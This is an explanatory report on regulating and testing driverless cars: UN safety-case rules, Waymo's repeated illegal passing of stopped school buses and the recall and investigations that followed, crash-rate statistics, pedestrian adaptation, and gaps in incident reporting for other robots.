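GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal in which the confirmatory tests check that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate, and the assessor can ask for more scenarios. The tests can take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and can be virtual. There are too few of them to prove that a car is safe, since even 300 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. But a small number can show that a simulator is inaccurate.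 If a simulator predicts one collision in 50 tests with a dummy and five happen on the track, the assessor has good reason to doubt all its other results, because an accurate simulator would be that far off only about three times in 1,000.

### Should the rules contain more fixed pass marks?

The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation told the forum in March that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of a parallel UN text, also contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure.

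There are good reasons for this choice. The same regulation has to cover a lorry on a motorway and a taxi outside a school, and a test that suits one is useless for the other. Developers can also train for a published test. They could tune a car to stop for a dummy that steps out at 5 km/h from behind a parked van, and learn little about whether it would stop for a child who runs at twice that speed from behind a queue. Fixed numbers can also build in a poor model of people. An earlier UN regulation, for cars that keep their lane on motorways, used a driver model with a fixed reaction time, and Scanlon and colleagues object that real reaction times depend on the situation.

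The drawback is that two competent assessors can look at the same evidence and disagree. This matters more than in a purely national system because the 1958 agreement behind the regulation provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer with a weak safety case has a reason to look for a lenient authority, and people in other countries would then encounter its cars on their roads. The standard of a "competent and careful" driver doesn't prevent this. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply that standard, and would let them use either a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. Under such guidance, one company could compare emergency braking from its car's own approach speed, as Waymo did, while another had to show that its car slows down near schools.

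The two approaches are compatible, and the case for adding a few fixed minimums is strong where a hazard is already known and serious. One could be Koopman's rule that a car should not move after a collision while someone may be underneath it. Assessors could vary the test's speed, dummy and position without announcing them, making it much harder to train for. The test could show that a car was unsafe, but passing it would not be proof of safety. China seems to be moving in this direction. Its representative said that its national rules build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, describes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

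The European Union already requires approval before a driverless vehicle goes on sale. Its rules, published in EUR-Lex, also require a safety management system, but they give assessors somewhat more specific guidance by setting parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for judging virtual test results. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. Its legal principles make the safety of a careful and competent human driver the minimum standard, but neither the Act nor the EU rules specify how slowly such a driver would pass a school.

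In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if a defect appears later. States such as California issue their own permits. The American representative welcomed the parallel UN text and said the government would publish it for comment. For now, the main federal check on how cautiously a car drives near children comes after something has gone wrong. When NHTSA opened its investigation into the Santa Monica collision, about 3,067 vehicles were already using the same generation of Waymo's driving system.

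## What operation reveals after release

A fleet on public streets soon encounters situations that nobody staged in tests before release. Its developer can learn from a failure only if someone notices it, finds the cause and checks that the fix worked. Between 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and there were problems at nearly every one of these steps.

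### From an incident to a tested repair

1. Detect the incident. A collision shows up in the car's sensors, but a car that illegally passes a bus without touching anyone may record nothing unusual.
2. Reconstruct it. Engineers work out what the machine sensed, predicted and planned at each moment.
3. Turn it into a test. They rebuild the encounter as a scenario, so that the tests include its variants as well as the original.
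4. Change the software.
5. Retest. The new version has to pass the new scenario and the old ones, because a repair can break something that used to work.
6. Check the repair in service, by comparing how often the failure happens before and after it.

Reconstructing an incident requires records from the car's software as well as video. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for at least 30 seconds of video before and after each school bus incident, any video of a remote assistant's involvement, the exact software version, and a rendering of the car's planned path beside the paths it had predicted for other road users. Different failures can look the same in a video from the bus, but with these records an engineer can tell whether the car failed to see the bus's stop arm, saw it and drove on anyway, or followed bad advice. Each failure needs a different repair and a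 different test.

### Atlanta and Austin, September to December 2025

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a local television station aired a video that month of a Waymo car driving round a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

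NHTSA's file listed a single incident, which the agency had learned about from the media. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been others. The agency's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, but this incident did not involve one. Waymo did notify NHTSA of the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened.

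NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, dates the first known event to the same day, 22 September, when Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found a cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

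Staying out of a bus's way and trying to predict what the bus will do are both sensible. The fault appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the older behavior of staying out of the way. The car would have passed a test that ended once it stopped for a school bus.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's 5 November letter assuring the district that updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction,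 since the rollout continued until 17 November.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions and attributed 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 passes Austin had counted. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the recall describes cars that stop or slow down and then start again too early, while many videos show cars that never visibly slowed. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes at least three patterns. Some cars didn't stop, some passed the first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus before passing the second, and others stopped for a few seconds and then drove around the bus. There was probably more than one cause. If so, even a perfect fix for the one in the recall would have left some illegal passes.

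In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different makers and a car park to test in. Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that there were another two or three violations afterwards. A car park is well suited to checking whether a car recognises each bus's lights and stop arm, but poorly suited to reproducing the recalled fault, which depended on the software classifying the car as being in a bus's way and so, probably, on moving traffic. Four hours is also too short to rule out an occasional failure.

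### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

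This failure differs from the one in the recall because the mistake was in an assistant's answer. The car had stopped correctly and asked whether it had to stay stopped. Better predictions of what the bus would do would not have corrected the assistant. Waymo might give assistants a clearer picture, or keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras show red lights on a bus, regardless of what anyone tells it. To choose between these repairs, Waymo needs to know what the assistant saw. A test at the assistant's desk could show how often such wrong answers happen.

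The NTSB is still investigating the causes of this incident and the similar ones in Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened in January 2026. The report's recommendations will not be binding, but they will be public, so other companies can learn from a failure that Waymo might otherwise have analysed in private.

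### Did the repair work?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the correction. The query will examine whether that correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

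Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). St-Pierre also reports the claim (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may have happened before the end of March or drawn no citation. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. Most of Austin's violations therefore came before the correction or within days of it, so NHTSA's majority probably includes many incidents that the district never listed. Bot Mutiny points out that the total is confidential in NHTSA's document, so outsiders can't check this.

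If Waymo's claim is right, it is decent evidence about Austin. The district recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November 2026 would have brought about 30 citations. By the rule of three, none in 20 weeks means the rate is now probably below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a cut of at least 90%.

The claim is much weaker evidence about other cities. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and police check the video before they issue a ticket. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people seeing the violations as they happened. In a town where no bus has a camera, a Waymo could pass buses every week without getting a citation.

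A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drives on illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief has said that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Suppose there are 3,000 and Waymo reviews the recording of every one. A single week without a violation would then show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000. The evidence from citations in Austin took most of a year to collect and does not give the rate per encounter.

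### What to do with the cars until the repair works

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, telling a local station that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

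Waymo has restricted its cars over other faults. When they had trouble around motorway construction zones in 2026, the company limited motorway driving until it could find the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming motorway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo also tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy for the risk of cars driving into floodwater (NHTSA, 2026). In both cases it temporarily narrowed the operational design domain, which Koopman thinks it should also have done around school buses.

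Waymo had some reason to refuse. If its cars really injure fewer pedestrians, withdrawing them for eight hours a day would send some of their passengers into cars that injure more. But this reason applies only to stopping the whole service. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times, treating every stopped school bus as though it were loading, or putting safety drivers back in the cars on those routes. The school district already has an app that tracks its buses. Any of these measures would have been somewhat inconvenient for Waymo but would have kept most of the benefit it claims.

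### How often driverless cars hit people

Waymo has by far the most published data. It says its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is human-driven vehicles on surface streets in the same areas over the same period, and crashes are counted regardless of fault. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes reductions of 94% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% in crashes with any reported injury. Crashes that injure pedestrians fell by 93% over the same miles, according to Quartz (2026).

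An earlier edition of Waymo's dashboard gives the same percentage reduction in crashes for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. It also reports how many fewer crashes Waymo had than human drivers would have had. Dividing this difference by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives Waymo's own.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
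|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, to March 2026 | 94% | 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured, earlier edition | 93% | 94 | 7 | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured, earlier edition | 86% | 65 | 9 | 74% to 94% |

The intervals are rough calculations that allow for chance in Waymo's small numbers but treat the human figures as exact. They are wide, but even their low ends are large reductions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, which Waymo puts at 92% and 82% respectively. For all injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, the study gives a reduction of 96% (interval 87% to 99%).

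Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but critics have stronger objections. One, reported by Quartz, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas answers much of this objection, but a taxi fleet can still use different streets at different hours from those drivers. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching the "competent and careful" driver in the UN regulation. For deaths, the fleet has still driven less than the 275 million miles that the RAND calculation requires even of a fleet with no deaths.

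Koopman's main objection is that most of the miles came from older software. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove some 14 million miles, or 6% of the total. If that release had doubled the number of crashes, the cumulative figure would have risen by only about 6%. NHTSA also amended its reporting order in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) records in its release notes, so a trend across that date may partly reflect changes in what companies had to report.

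Crash figures leave out some kinds of harm. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Crash figures would not include a patient who waited longer for an ambulance because a stalled car blocked its way.

### Why a safe average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo can have a low crash rate and still pass school buses illegally, because illegal passes rarely end in a collision. Blad quotes a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States make 42 million of them a year, and nearly all end without injury. Waymo's supporters and critics often cite the crash rate and the illegal passes against each other, as if the two facts were incompatible.

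Suppose that one in 50,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child. Waymo's 25 ticketed passes in Austin would then cause 0.0005 injuries on average, and 2,500 passes would cause 0.05. The fleet's record is seven pedestrian injuries against an expected 94. The failure could therefore become a hundred times as common without visibly affecting the crash rate, and a developer who relied on crashes to detect it would not find it until a car hit a child.

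Waymo noted in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That probably makes an illegal pass by a Waymo less dangerous than one by a driver looking at a phone. But the law requires drivers to stop because a bus hides children, and good sensors help only once a child comes into view.

It is harder to say whether Waymo's cars were worse than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly one per 100 human drivers, and concludes that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse. But Waymo's fleet averaged about 1,000 miles per car each week in autumn 2025, five times as much as someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. Per mile, the gap shrinks from twelve times to a little over two. It could be wider per encounter with a school bus, because taxis do much of their driving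 at hours when no school buses are running. Waymo says its performance is "superior to human drivers", but neither Waymo nor Koopman can prove their claim without the number of encounters.

Koopman's comparison of how human drivers and Waymo respond to tickets is more convincing. About 98% of the people Austin ticketed in one term did not get a second ticket that term. Waymo paid its tickets on time, according to the district's police, but its cars kept passing buses. A fine changes a human driver's behaviour directly, but it changes a fleet's only if someone in the company passes it on to the engineers and they find the fault.

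### When people learn what the machine will do

All these figures describe people who are still getting used to driverless cars. Tests before release can't show how people will behave after meeting the same machine a hundred times.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to predict how pedestrians would behave around driverless cars. He treated a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Pedestrians now wait at the kerb because a driver might not see them or might not stop. A car that reliably yields removes that risk, so he expected pedestrians to step out with impunity. This would make city centres more pleasant to walk in but would slow down trips by driverless car.

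With invented numbers, suppose that crossing at once instead of waiting is worth 1 point to a pedestrian and being hit costs 1,000. Let q be the chance that the car doesn't stop. Crossing at once is worth:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000

The expected value of stepping out is above zero only if q, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below about one in 1,000. If one human driver in 20 fails to stop, the value is about −49, so the pedestrian waits. It rises to about +0.9 with a driverless car that fails to stop once in 10,000 times, so the pedestrian walks. Pedestrians don't calculate this, but those who repeatedly see cars stop for them may come to act as though they had.

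People who step out in front of a driverless car depend on it to stop. Suppose that people step out at the last moment in one encounter in 100, and that the car hits them in one of every 10,000 such cases. If the habit spreads to ten encounters in 100, the car will hit ten times as many people, although its software is the same and would pass every test it passed before. Someone used to cautious driverless taxis may also step out in front of a human driver, and any resulting harm would not appear in a driverless fleet's records.

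Field evidence on this prediction is limited. The Stanford study with a driver disguised as a car seat came before it, and most of the people in the study were encountering such a car for the first time, so it could not show whether people change their behaviour with experience. The father who stepped in front of a Waymo in August 2026 fits the prediction only loosely, because he was protecting his child. The evidence for deliberate obstruction is stronger. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a driverless taxi, and they published instructions. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who kept blocking a robot's way even after it asked them to let it pass.

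People also adapt by becoming more careful. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. This may protect children, but it also affects the evidence, because if drivers hold children back until the Waymo has gone, fewer dangerous encounters will occur even if the car is no better.

To measure whether people learn to act differently around driverless cars, a company could compare its recordings of the same crossings every few months. It would count how often people step out less than, say, three seconds ahead of its cars, and how often they do so ahead of human-driven cars. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% for its cars but stays at 5% for human-driven ones, people are probably treating the driverless cars differently. Waymo's fleet must record a great many such crossings every week.

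Before release, a developer could at least use simulation to explore how pedestrians might adapt to the car. The simulated pedestrian from Aalto learned to cross in traffic that never yielded. If researchers trained another among cars that always stopped, it would probably step out more readily, and testers could see whether the car still had enough room to brake. This would show what people might eventually learn to do, but not how quickly or how many would learn it.

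### Reporting incidents with other machines

The school bus failures came to light through a television station, cameras on buses and a company that monitored its own fleet. A robot that blocks a corridor in a care home has fewer witnesses, and the people it inconveniences may not be able to complain. Whether anyone outside the company hears about it depends mostly on the legal category of the machine. In the United States, the main duties are:

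| Machine | Who must report, and what |
|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse robot | The employer: a worker's death within eight hours; a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours |
| Care robot that counts as a medical device | The manufacturer: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again |
| Robot sold for use at home | The company: a defect that could create a substantial hazard, within 24 hours of learning of it |
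| Small drone under the standard federal rules | The pilot in charge: a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, within ten days |
| Delivery robot on the pavement | No dedicated federal duty; some cities set conditions in their permits |

The rule for medical devices is the most useful to testers because it covers a malfunction that hurt nobody this time. Under the rule for employers, nobody would have to report a robot arm that missed a worker's head by a centimetre every day. The largest gap in reporting is for pavement robots, which are neither road vehicles nor, usually, products that anybody has bought. Mark Chaney's collision with one in West Hollywood became known through news coverage, and there is no national count of such collisions.

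None of these schemes requires companies to report how many encounters their machines have with people, so ten injuries could reflect either a dangerous robot or a widely used one. Most reports also lack details testers would need to recreate the event, such as the software version, what the machine predicted the person would do, and whether the person was a child or used a wheelchair. Even on the roads, where reporting is most developed, companies don't have to routinely report near misses or traffic violations, and they have refused to disclose how often remote assistants step in.

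A workable rule for other machines could at first require companies to report only the hours their robots worked, the number of times one came within a set distance of a person, and every contact or emergency stop near someone, along with the software version. Most robots that work near people already measure those distances to avoid hitting anyone. Regulators would still have to agree on what counts as an encounter, which is easier for a robot crossing a pavement than for one that spends all day in the same room as a resident.
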